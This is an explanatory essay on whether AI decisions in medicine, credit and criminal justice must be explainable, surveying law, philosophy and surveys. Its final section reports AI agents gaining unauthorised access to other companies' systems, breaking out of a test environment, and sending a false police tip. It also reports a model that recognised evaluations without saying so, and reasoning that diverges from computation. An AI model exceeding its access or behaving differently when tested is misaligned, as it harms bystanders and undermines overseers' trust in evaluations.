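The rules differ in who sets the standard and in whether a human decision-maker makes a difference.

| Rule | Who or what sets the standard | What the affected person gets | If a human makes the final decision |
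|---|---|---|---|
| *Bolam* | Professional custom | What responsible doctors usually disclose | Same duty |
| *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* | What a reasonable patient would want; in the UK, also what this patient would want | Material risks and reasonable alternatives | Same duty |
| US credit law | Fixed right | Principal reasons for a refusal | Same duty |
| GDPR | Fixed right | The principles applied, in plain terms | Usually no right, unless the human draws strongly on the score |
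| AI Act, Article 86 | Fixed right | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Right remains |
| *Loomis* | The court | The score and the answers behind it | Required before a court may use the score |

Under the GDPR and Quebec's health-care law, people can lose their right to be told the reasons for a decision when a human makes it, though many want both a human decision-maker and reasons. US credit law avoids this problem because an applicant's right to reasons depends only on whether the lender refused them. Article 86 of the EU AI Act may also avoid it once fully in effect.

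Patients have the most freedom to do without an explanation. Under *Montgomery*, a patient may choose not to hear about risks. A doctor may withhold information only in exceptional cases, such as an emergency or when telling the patient would seriously harm her health. A patient who cares only about accuracy can therefore accept a black-box system without further discussion, and another patient can ask about everything that matters to her.

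A borrower can ignore the lender's letter or never request an explanation, but she can't as easily trade away her right to one. The US duty to explain has no exception for applicants who would accept an unexplained decision for a cheaper loan. In Europe, someone can explicitly consent to a fully automated decision and still keep the right to contest it. Fixed rights like these protect people who don't yet know they will need an explanation. They also prevent lenders from offering a more accurate but unexplainable model to customers who would prefer one.

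California rules that start to apply in 2027 require businesses to notify consumers before using automated decision systems and to offer an opt-out and a way to appeal, as Bauer and colleagues describe. A consumer who objects to opacity could refuse the system without first getting an explanation.

Loomis had no such choice. He wanted the explanation, but the vendor kept it secret. The judge had to give reasons for the sentence, but could do so without knowing how the score worked. *Loomis* left defendants in Wisconsin with less right to learn what raised their scores than credit card applicants have to learn why a bank refused them. The British jurors considered explanations more important in criminal justice than in any other field they discussed, including hiring. If they saw credit as they saw hiring, they would have given the defendant the stronger right.

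## Arguments over whose tolerance should set the standard

Lawmakers have mostly decided field by field how much decision-makers must explain. Philosophers have looked for a more general principle but disagree about what it should be. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications that argue about whether medical AI must be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. The standard could depend on accuracy alone, on a right to explanation, on each affected person's choice, on expert judgment or on a vote by informed citizens.

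### Accuracy first

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring medical AI to be explainable, because patients need diagnoses and treatments that work, and medicine often discovers that something works long before anyone knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. A less accurate AI system will miss more diseases or send more healthy people for unnecessary tests. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes London's warning that, without proof of offsetting benefits, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice." He concluded that hospitals should judge an AI system by how well it performs a specific task in careful tests, and should not choose a worse system because the better one is opaque.

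London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an operation that removes far more than the tumour, because a theory of cancer predicted that taking more tissue would make the disease less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually proved the theory wrong.

The comparison with aspirin has a weakness. A doctor who didn't know how aspirin worked could still tell a patient that she was prescribing it because he had a headache and aspirin relieves headaches. The woman with the mammogram wants to know why she in particular needs another scan, and her doctor can only repeat the score. London could reply that a well-tested score is a reason in itself, like the result of a blood test, which is fair if the tests included enough women like her.

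Accuracy tests can miss dangers in how a model would be used. In a well-known example, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network for predicting pneumonia deaths gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

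London replies that the network worked as intended, and that the mistake would be to use a prediction of how patients fare under normal care to decide who needs care. He is right about the source of the danger, but someone has to notice it. Checking the predictions against past records would only have confirmed them, whereas anyone can look at a readable model and see how it treats asthma.

Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. A doctor still has to interpret its output and decide what to do, and people who find an algorithm opaque are more likely to reject its advice even when the advice is good. A system can't help patients if doctors won't use it, so if enough doctors refuse to use black boxes, developers have a reason to build systems that doctors can understand, even if the refusal is mere prejudice. Some tasks also don't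 need maximum accuracy. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some users only wanted AI to draw a pathologist's attention to suspicious areas of an image.

Doctors' reluctance is a poor basis for a lasting rule, since they can change their minds. Most of the British clinicians who discussed ECGs didn't insist on explanations from an accurate program. A more serious problem is that accurate systems may not improve patients' health, but the same is true of readable ones. London himself wants trials that measure the effects on patients. The two sides could therefore agree to compare both kinds of system in hospitals and use whichever leaves patients better off. Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could bring large benefits, and reject only a blanket preference for accuracy.

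In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) describes experiments outside medicine in which accurate AI did not improve people's decisions. In one, participants trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% of the time with an AI that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. In another, professional recruiters judged job candidates less well with an 85% accurate AI than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

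These results show that accuracy alone is a poor guide to outcomes, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman admits that common explanation methods have made little or no difference in such experiments, though he cites a few in which explanations designed for the task reduced overreliance. He also concedes that concern for outcomes is no reason to reject an opaque system that still leads to better results.

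### A hypothetical 10,000 decisions

An explainable model can make up for lower accuracy if its explanations help people correct enough of its errors. In an invented example, a black box gets 1,000 of 10,000 decisions wrong and an explainable model gets 1,500 wrong. Assume that all errors are equally bad and that nobody corrects the black box's. The explainable model then does better only if explanations help people correct more than 500 of its errors, or more than a third.

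People do catch some black-box errors. A patient may notice that a diagnosis doesn't fit their symptoms, and a borrower can spot wrong data without knowing how the model used them. Suppose people correct a share *b* of the black box's errors and a share *e* of the explainable model's. The explainable model ends with fewer errors only if 1,500(1 − *e*) is less than 1,000(1 − *b*), so *e* must be greater than 1/3 + 2*b*/3.

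| Share of black-box errors corrected | Black-box errors left | Share of the explainable model's errors that people must correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | More than 33% |
| 10% | 900 | More than 40% |
| 25% | 750 | More than 50% |
| 50% | 500 | More than 67% |

If people correct the same share of errors with both models, the black box remains more accurate unless they correct every error. Explanations therefore have to make people much better at finding errors. The British credit experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, because participants who saw only a list of the applicant's data judged decisions better than those who saw how the algorithm had used that data.

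Reviewers also make new mistakes. If they wrongly overturn 2% of the explainable model's 8,500 correct decisions, they add 170 errors. They would then have to correct more than 670 of the model's original 1,500 errors, or about 45%, to beat a black box that nobody overrules. If they also wrongly overturned 2% of the black box's 9,000 correct decisions, the share they would have to correct would fall back to about 33%.

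In lending, the target could be much higher because applicants contest only refusals. If half of the explainable model's 1,500 errors were loans that it should have refused, hardly anyone would complain about those 750. The other 750 would be wrong refusals, and applicants would have to get more than 500 of them corrected, or over two-thirds.

If the gap in accuracy were smaller, and the explainable model made only 1,020 errors, people would have to correct just over 20 of them, about 2%. The case for putting accuracy first is therefore much stronger for scans than for credit or criminal records, where readable models often perform nearly as well as black boxes.

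### Whether AI faces a double standard

London's comparison with ordinary medicine is part of a broader complaint that people expect more of AI than of human decision-makers. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people often don't know why they decided as they did. A loan officer may take a liking to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later give respectable reasons that he sincerely believes. Courts and customers accept reasons in everyday terms, such as too much existing debt, without asking for a record of his brain activity.

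Zerilli and colleagues conclude that if AI systems can supply reasons of that kind, demanding access to their inner workings as well would be unfair. They criticise a 2018 House of Lords committee for being willing to delay the use of deep neural networks in important decisions until the networks could provide full explanations. They do support a right to an explanation, as long as the explanation required is at the level of the reasons people give each other.

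According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that the double standard arises because people wrongly believe they understand how others make decisions. If so, part of the demand for explainable AI comes from a mistake. But someone who recognised the mistake might demand more explanation from judges and doctors instead of less from AI.

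Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that AI needs closer scrutiny even if it is as transparent as people. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly stable and alike. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and serve different goals, so experience with one may reveal little about the next. For example, people know roughly how a prejudiced judge behaves, but an AI system could discriminate in ways nobody has seen before.

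But familiar prejudice can do just as much damage, and Zerilli and colleagues think biased data are easier to correct than a biased person. Statisticians can also look for discrimination in a black box's decisions without explaining any of them, though they may miss kinds they haven't thought of. Hill's argument is a good reason to test each new system thoroughly, but a weaker reason to explain each decision to the person it affects.

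People can also reasonably expect more of software than of a judge, because engineers can inspect and redesign software but not a judge's mind. When a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia in 2018 and killed 189 people, a flight-control program had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The simple explanation is that the program responded to a signal that the nose was too high, but to prevent another crash, engineers also had to know that it relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. This supports giving investigators access to a system, but most passengers or patients would have little use for the technical details.

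A human decision-maker's reasons can be useful even if they were worked out after an initial hunch. A higher court can check whether a judge's written reasons justify the sentence, and lawyers can quote them in later cases. A SHAP list shows which factors raised a defendant's score, but not why those factors should count against him.

### Explanation as a right

In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to have the rules that govern them explained and justified to them. She bases this right on an important interest that people share, so it would still hold even if most respondents in a poll preferred accuracy.

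Vredenburgh's argument begins with institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and many lenders. To look after their interests there, people must be able to influence the rules, plan their behaviour around them and get mistakes corrected. She calls this informed self-advocacy, and argues that such institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can engage in it. Because opaque decisions threaten that ability, she concludes that people have a right to explanations if these are necessary to protect it and not too burdensome to provide.

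People often need more than the facts about a decision to know whether they have grounds to complain. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs that required a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Without a lawyer in the family, most applicants wouldn't know they had grounds to complain unless the employer explained why it thought the test was relevant to the job.

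Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to state their general rules, give the reasons for them and say what people can do to meet them, and she wants people to have free help from experts. She doesn't require a detailed account of every decision. One of her examples is an Australian program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. If a woman earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six, the program would assume she had earned $1,000 every fortnight. It could then claim she owed money for benefits she was entitled to in the months without income. Once she knows the rule, she can see the mistake without an explanation of her own case.

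A neural network may have no rule that anyone can state so simply. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have good reason to want are difficult or impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Cordasco and Véliz point to decisions whose criteria nobody can fix in advance, such as, perhaps, choosing the most promising of several scientists. They argue that insisting on true, checkable reasons in such cases makes decisions worse, whether a human or an AI makes them. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require a detailed explanation. *No right to an explanation* denies that there is such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

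Vredenburgh anticipates part of this objection. If a high-stakes decision imposes harm or concerns something people are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that give them no chance to learn how to comply with the rules. If it distributes other benefits, she would accept simpler and somewhat inaccurate explanations. She would be strict about criminal justice and about credit, which she treats as an entitlement. But she also requires the burdens a right imposes to be justifiable to each person, including a borrower whom a black box would have correctly approved and the explainable model wrongly refuses.

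Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, start from the decision-maker's obligations instead. They argue that decision-makers owe people proper consideration and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. This could explain why a bank might wrong an applicant by relying on a score it doesn't understand, even if she never asks for reasons and has no use for them.

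Buijsman also considers fairness and autonomy good reasons to require explanations, but he thinks people need an explanation of the decision, not necessarily of the AI. He describes a health insurer that lets an AI approve claims and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without AI, so anyone whose claim is rejected can get the employee's reasons. In a Swedish breast-screening study, an AI replaced one of the usual two radiologists, and a woman went for further tests if either the AI or the remaining radiologist suspected cancer. Doctors could then base the final diagnosis on those tests.

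This only partly solves the problem for the woman with the mammogram. If the extra scan finds a tumour, her doctor can explain the diagnosis, but he still can't explain why she needed the scan. A court could copy the insurer by letting an opaque score recommend release and having a judge decide all other cases without using the score. But the judge would still know that the system hadn't recommended release for the defendants she sees.

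### Letting each person choose

People disagree about how much accuracy an explanation is worth, and the obvious way to respect their differences is to let them choose for themselves. If adults have authority over risks to themselves, understand the options, can refuse either one, and make a choice that mainly affects them, then neither experts nor a majority needs to set the standard for them. The woman with the mammogram comes close to meeting these conditions, since she can decline the scan and most of the consequences will be hers.

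Some critics doubt that anyone can give informed consent to advice that nobody can explain. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity* replies that patients already consent to treatment for illnesses of unknown cause, and that a doctor who combines an AI's output with other evidence can explain her own reasoning. It adds that if the AI is the only basis for her advice, an explanation would be pointless because she couldn't assess it. That last claim goes too far, because even without independent evidence about a patient, a doctor can see that something is wrong with a network that relies on the word "portable".

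A patient can also learn a lot about an opaque system. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) lists questions that patients might reasonably ask, including what the AI advised, whether the doctor followed that advice, how good the system is, whether it is racially biased and whether its developer has a conflict of interest. Doctors could answer most of these without knowing how the system works internally. Explaining why the AI suggested one disease and not another is harder, and Ploug and Holm argue that most current explanation methods don't answer that question for an individual patient either.

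Consent works less well for borrowers because refusing can be expensive. A bank might, for example, charge 6% on a $200,000 mortgage if the applicant accepts a black-box decision and 7% if she wants one that it can explain. The explanation would cost her about $2,000 in the first year, and she would have to choose before knowing whether she would need it. A wealthy applicant could afford to insist on it, but a poorer one would probably give it up.

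A defendant may have even less freedom. If he can accept an opaque risk score today or spend two weeks in jail waiting for a judge, his agreement mostly shows that he wants to get out of jail. Refusing the score might also make the judge suspect that he expected a bad one. For his consent to mean much, the alternative would have to be about as quick, and the court would have to not hold the choice against him.

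Some choices also affect other people. Patients waiting for kidneys compete for the same organs, so one who insisted on a less accurate matching system could deprive another of a better match. A released defendant may hurt someone who never agreed to either system. Waiving an explanation can also harm others, because discrimination often becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. If most loan applicants gave up their right to reasons, a biased lender would be harder to catch. This is one reason Vredenburgh wants experts who are free to use and who collect complaints.

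Individual choice also leads to more errors. In the hypothetical example, if 6,000 people chose the black box and 4,000 chose the explainable model, each group would have 600 errors before any corrections, for a total of 1,200. That is 200 more than if everyone had used the black box. Someone who believes in consent has to accept those extra errors, as long as the 4,000 knew about the difference in accuracy.

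### Paternalism in both directions

A hospital may be able to afford only one system, so somebody has to choose for patients who disagree. A regulator that bans black boxes to protect patients is acting paternalistically, because it overrides their choices. Nearly all the British jurors preferred the black box for diagnosing strokes. A ban would expose patients who agree with them to a higher risk of misdiagnosis in exchange for an explanation they don't want.

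A right to an explanation need not be paternalistic, since a patient can decline to hear it. The ban is different because it also takes away the more accurate system. The regulator might answer that healthy people underestimate how much they would want reasons after a mistake. That could be true, but it is mainly a reason to tell patients this might happen before they choose. The regulator could also argue that readable systems protect other patients by exposing faults. That argument isn't paternalistic, but it needs evidence that people do find the faults.

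Imposing a black box on patients who object can be equally paternalistic. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that once AI surpasses doctors, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to align their conclusions with it. A doctor who took this as a reason to override an unwilling patient would make the same mistake as the regulator. Competent patients can refuse even life-saving treatment, so they should be able to refuse an AI's advice. It is less clear that they can demand an explainable alternative, because paying for a second system may leave less money for other patients.

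Banks usually impose black boxes to reduce defaults, and courts to protect the public. Their decisions may be justified, but they can't defend them by telling a refused borrower or a detained defendant that the system was for his own good. If the score was wrong, he is harmed by a system that mainly benefits others. He therefore has a stronger claim than the patient to reasons he can challenge, even if the black box makes fewer errors overall.

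### Mistakes or values

Experts know more than the public about how accurate AI systems are and how far an explanation can be trusted. If the public disagrees with them only because it knows less, experts should set the standard. Researchers have debated a similar question about other technologies for decades.

*Perception of Risk* (1987), a review by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes a study in which several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. As with AI opacity, laypeople were more cautious than experts in one case and less cautious in another.

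The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Laypeople could estimate deaths reasonably well when asked, but their judgments of risk also depended on whether a hazard was new, whether it could kill many people at once and whether those exposed to it had any control. Slovic considers these legitimate concerns that experts' risk assessments tend to leave out.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more sceptical, arguing in *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's work, that many public fears come from factual mistakes. Vivid examples make some dangers seem more common than they are, and people often overlook what they would lose by avoiding a technology. He wants governments to respect people's considered values without adopting their errors, and to rely on careful comparisons of costs and benefits.

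Opinions about AI can contain both factual beliefs and value judgments. A patient may want an explanation because she thinks a SHAP list shows exactly how a model reached its diagnosis, or because she doesn't realise that the system that offers one misses more tumours. An expert can correct either belief. But a borrower may understand the accuracy figures and still prefer a decision he can challenge. An engineer's knowledge of neural networks doesn't make her a better judge of how much being able to challenge it is worth to him. Experts' preferences may also reflect their own interests, such as a doctor's fear of liability.

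One way to separate mistakes from values is to give people good information and see which opinions change. Polls that never mention what must be given up to get an explanation are especially open to Sunstein's criticism. After hearing days of evidence, the British jurors still wanted explanations much more often in criminal justice than in health care, so ignorance probably doesn't explain that difference.

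### Leaving it to informed citizens

A court system can't run a different risk model for every voter, so some choices have to be collective. Experts can supply the facts for such a choice but have no special authority over how to weigh an explanation against accuracy. If everyone who lives under a rule should have an equal say in it, and people decide better when they know the facts, then informed citizens should set the standard.

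The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that AI systems create new power over people and strengthen existing power. He thinks this power needs legitimate authority even if it produces the best possible outcomes. People must also be able to know about this power and challenge it, according to *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, a summary of his argument by the research group MINT.

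This would limit what citizens could approve. They might vote for a system whose individual outputs nobody can explain, but they would first have to know that it exists, what it is for and how often it is wrong. Buijsman discusses proposals to also tell citizens about the system's biases and how well human oversight and appeals work. Officials could publish all of this without explaining how the model reaches its outputs.

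The greatest danger in letting voters set the standard is that most of them have little to lose. Few expect to stand trial, so they might give up a defendant's explanation for a small gain in public safety. They may also misjudge what defendants want, as people who didn't claim benefits misjudged claimants in the UK experiment on benefit decisions. A citizens' jury that mirrors the population could easily have no members who have been denied bail.

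Organisers can reserve jury places for defendants and call them as witnesses, but the other jurors can still outvote them. Guaranteeing some explanations regardless of the majority's view would protect defendants more strongly, as many constitutions do with the right to a fair trial. Vredenburgh's argument could support this guarantee for decisions that impose serious harm, while citizens could still decide how much accuracy hospitals should give up for explanations.

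Voters could fairly complain if philosophers or judges set the minimum standard without consulting anyone. Defendants and former prisoners would be the best people to ask first, because they know what it is like to contest a decision while in custody.

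## AI systems that experts cannot fully explain either

A program that scores mammograms does one job, and its maker can test how well it does that job. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can help a doctor with a diagnosis, draft a bank's refusal letters and run commands on a company's computers. Even the developers of these models can't fully explain how the models work, and many of the people at risk from them never use them.

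### How much the builders understand

Outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers don't understand how their own AI systems work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, says they are right to be concerned and calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break models down into parts that people can understand and to work out how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months, including tools that translate some of a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already monitors its models with such tools, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main protection. Google DeepMind's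 team also gave up its focus on full reverse-engineering, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools. While a language model works, its internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe the list in words and another to rebuild the list from the description, and they reward both when the rebuilt list is close to the original. A description that leaves out something important makes the list harder to rebuild, so the descriptions become more informative during training.

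Some of the descriptions revealed that a model had inferred a user's gender or occupation from the conversation. An auditor might use the tool to check whether a model that assesses loan applications has guessed an applicant's sex, although this alone wouldn't prove that the guess affected the decision. The training also doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. They are post hoc explanations and, like SHAP lists, can be wrong in a particular case.

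Many general-purpose models write out their reasoning before they answer, and any of them will give a reason if asked. But this written reasoning often differs from the computation that produced the answer, according to research cited in *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the skin cancer experiment, wrong advice did more damage when it came with a reason written by a language model. A patient who asks a chatbot to justify its advice could likewise become more confident in the advice without learning how the chatbot reached it.

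Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding these models. Early studies of image networks found neurons, the small units that make up a network, that responded to unrelated things such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, which would make them very hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that ordinary design flaws cause this mixing instead. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one well-known early network, but he reports that standard design improvements raise the interpretable share to 99% or more. He thinks people can now understand most neurons in even very large language models.

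Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis. Understanding individual neurons is also easier than knowing why millions of them together produced a particular diagnosis. If he is right, though, experts could eventually find the reasons for a model's output and would then have to explain them in terms a patient or borrower understands.

### One model behind many decisions

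The FDA authorised Clairity's program for a single purpose and required tests on representative patients. A regulator can't test a general-purpose model this way for every use, because nobody has a complete list of its uses.

Companies also build products on models they didn't make. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that guides ready-made language models through a diagnosis. It raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. If a hospital asked Microsoft why such a system had suggested a disease, part of the explanation might depend on another company's model, which that company might not be able to explain either.

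When many organisations use the same model, its mistakes also repeatedly affect the same people, as a German participant in one of the 2019 workshops feared. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one good applicant in a thousand is refused by all three. If the banks switch to a shared model that wrongly refuses just 5%, each bank makes half as many mistakes, but one good applicant in 20 can't borrow from any of them.

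Real banks already rely on similar credit records, so their mistakes overlap and the change would be smaller. Still, average accuracy could improve while some applicants were much worse off. They would need an explanation more than before, because they could no longer just try another bank.

### What an explanation costs when AI is more accurate

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared the diagnostic system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% correctly and physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36% correctly, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

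The table compares these results with the choice that the British juries faced in 2019 between an unexplained system and a fully explained one.

| Per 100 patients | Errors by the more accurate option | Errors by the alternative | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| British juries (invented figures) | 5 (unexplained AI) | 25 (explained AI) | 20 |
| Very hard cases | 17 (MAI-DxO) | 64 (physicians) | 47 |
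| Emergency cases | 20 (MAI-DxO) | 53 (physicians) | 33 |

Microsoft measured larger gaps in diagnostic accuracy between the AI system MAI-DxO and doctors than the juries' exaggerated 20 points. If the results held in practice, a patient with a very hard case who insisted on a doctor's reasoning would be nearly four times as likely to get the wrong diagnosis. Even if nobody caught any of MAI-DxO's errors, the doctors' reasons would make up for this only if they helped someone catch 47 of the doctors' 64 errors, or 73%. In the emergency cases, someone would have to catch 33 of 53, or 62%.

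Microsoft's figures compare MAI-DxO with doctors and do not include an explainable AI system. They show what might be lost by relying on a doctor instead of MAI-DxO. The loss from making such a system explainable could be larger or smaller.

Patients may not have to choose between the two, either. MAI-DxO asks questions and orders tests step by step, so a doctor can see what information it had, even if she can't tell how it weighed that information. She can also confirm many of its diagnoses with a biopsy or a blood test, then explain the result to the patient. A forecast such as the mammogram score can't be confirmed this way.

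The simulated cases also leave out much of what happens with real patients. The original benchmark turned 304 published cases into exercises in which a doctor or an AI chose what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case supplied the answers. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and hide embarrassing details, and doctors learn from examining them. The hardest cases came from a medical journal that publishes them because they are instructive, so they are not representative of the patients doctors see on a normal day. Because every case ends in a diagnosis, the benchmark also can't measure how often the system would find a disease in someone healthy.

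A real hospital would send many of the hardest cases to specialists, who might do better than the generalists in the study. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not establish whether patients would be healthier, and Microsoft plans a hospital study. But even if the gap on hard cases were only a quarter as large in hospitals, refusing the system would mean about 12 fewer correct diagnoses per hundred such cases.

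### What researchers and the public think

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would know the true reasons for AI systems' choices. This was a forecast, so it doesn't show how many of the researchers would find this opacity acceptable.

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about what AI will do. In a Pew comparison reported in Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 84% of experts and 44% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. For school education, the figures were 61% and 24%. These questions did not mention opacity, and an expert might be optimistic about medicine because she expects explanations to improve or because she thinks patients can do without them.

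*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys, all based on random samples. In each survey, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In Pew's, for example, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser also cites a September poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

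None of these answers shows how much opacity people would accept. Someone with a negative view of AI may worry that nobody understands it, or she may worry about her job.

Keswani and colleagues asked 150 Americans directly about hidden reasoning by describing three kinds of AI to them. One could not produce an accurate explanation of how it had reached its output. Another could, but its reasoning could feel "unfamiliar or foreign". The third could too, and its designers had made its reasoning mirror that of a thoughtful, informed person. Participants read that all three were equally accurate.

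When asked whether they could imagine any situation in which they would prefer the human-like AI, 86.6% of participants said yes, though one such situation was enough for a yes. The researchers then asked which AI they would prefer in 16 areas, and a statistically significant majority chose the human-like AI in five, including bail, medical allocation and military targeting. Participants were least likely to prefer either AI for tasks such as predicting the weather and scheduling meetings.

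Most participants also considered accuracy essential in AI for self-driving cars and kidney allocation, and more than half rated a truthful account of the AI's reasoning as essential or very desirable. When they ranked possible systems for these two uses, a human-like AI that people could easily understand and modify came first. A human-like AI that people could easily understand but not modify came second, and a machine-like AI that people could easily understand and modify came third.

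These rankings suggest that people want more than a true explanation. A bank could give a borrower an accurate account of a model's reasoning that still made no sense to her. But the wording may also have affected the rankings, since the human-like AI had the most flattering description and few people would object to a "thoughtful, informed person".

Participants in the survey also didn't have to give up any accuracy. The British jurors had to choose between accuracy and an explanation, and nearly all of them chose the more accurate, unexplained system for matching kidneys. The same people could give both answers. To find out how much opacity people would accept in a general-purpose model, a pollster could ask whether they would delay a more accurate medical AI by a year so that outside experts could study how it works.

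### Risks nobody can accept for everyone else

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also reports that Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies, and that Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. The affected organisations had not chosen to accept the risks of an unexplained model in return for its benefits.

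A patient who accepts a black-box diagnosis takes most of the risk herself, and her neighbour can choose differently. In a town of 1,000 people, 900 might accept the risks of an unexplained model in return for better medicine, while 100 might not. A hospital could use the model to diagnose only the 900. But if the model could also disable the town's power supply, either everyone would face that risk or nobody would. Letting the 100 block the model would deny the other 900 its benefits, while letting the 900 outvote them would expose the 100 to a danger they had refused.

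Support for an opaque diagnosis doesn't show that people would accept an opaque model whose failures could harm everyone. British jurors chose the opaque system for diagnosing strokes because the patient would benefit from its accuracy, whereas a bystander may get nothing in return for the risk and in that respect is more like a defendant than a patient. Slovic's work on other technologies suggests that laypeople worry more about hazards that they can't control and that can kill many people at once.

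But a bystander may have less use for an explanation of her own. A borrower who is told why she was refused a loan can use the reasons to correct her record, while someone whose power has failed can't do much with a list of factors. She needs an investigator to find the fault and someone with the authority to make the company fix it. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. For shared risks, then, whether anyone can produce an explanation matters more than whether each person gets one.

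The argument for putting accuracy first is also weaker here. Alex John London defended opaque medical AI by arguing that careful tests can show how well it works. This is reasonable for misdiagnoses, which are common enough to count, but a failure that could harm a whole country would have to be extremely rare to be acceptable. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one in a million tasks, a tester would need to run about three million independent tasks without a failure.

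For test results to justify trust in a model, the tasks have to resemble real use, and the model has to respond to them as it would in real use. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Someone could therefore accept an unexplained diagnosis because tests support it, and still insist that experts understand a model before it controls a power grid.

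People could lose a lot from that demand if experts never reach such an understanding. They would lose less if developers could restrict the model's access, so that it could suggest diagnoses but not interact with the grid.

### Who could decide

O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI must not become more capable if that makes it harder for people to scrutinise. A legislature could apply this principle by barring developers from releasing a model that is harder to examine than the one it replaces. This would stop opacity from increasing with each new model, but it could keep a better diagnostic system from patients who would gladly use it. The rule is easier to justify for models that act on their own than for models that only advise a doctor.

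Regulators could enforce a rule like this and make companies hand over information that they would prefer to keep secret. They also answer to elected governments, at least indirectly. But medical and financial regulators each have authority only over their own sector, so neither is well placed to judge the overall risk of a model that both hospitals and banks use. A new regulator with wider powers would still depend on developers for much of its knowledge.

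Outside evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can test models they did not build and have no reason to sell. They may be best able to estimate how likely a failure is, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. They also need access to the models, and a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it from an evaluator it finds too critical.

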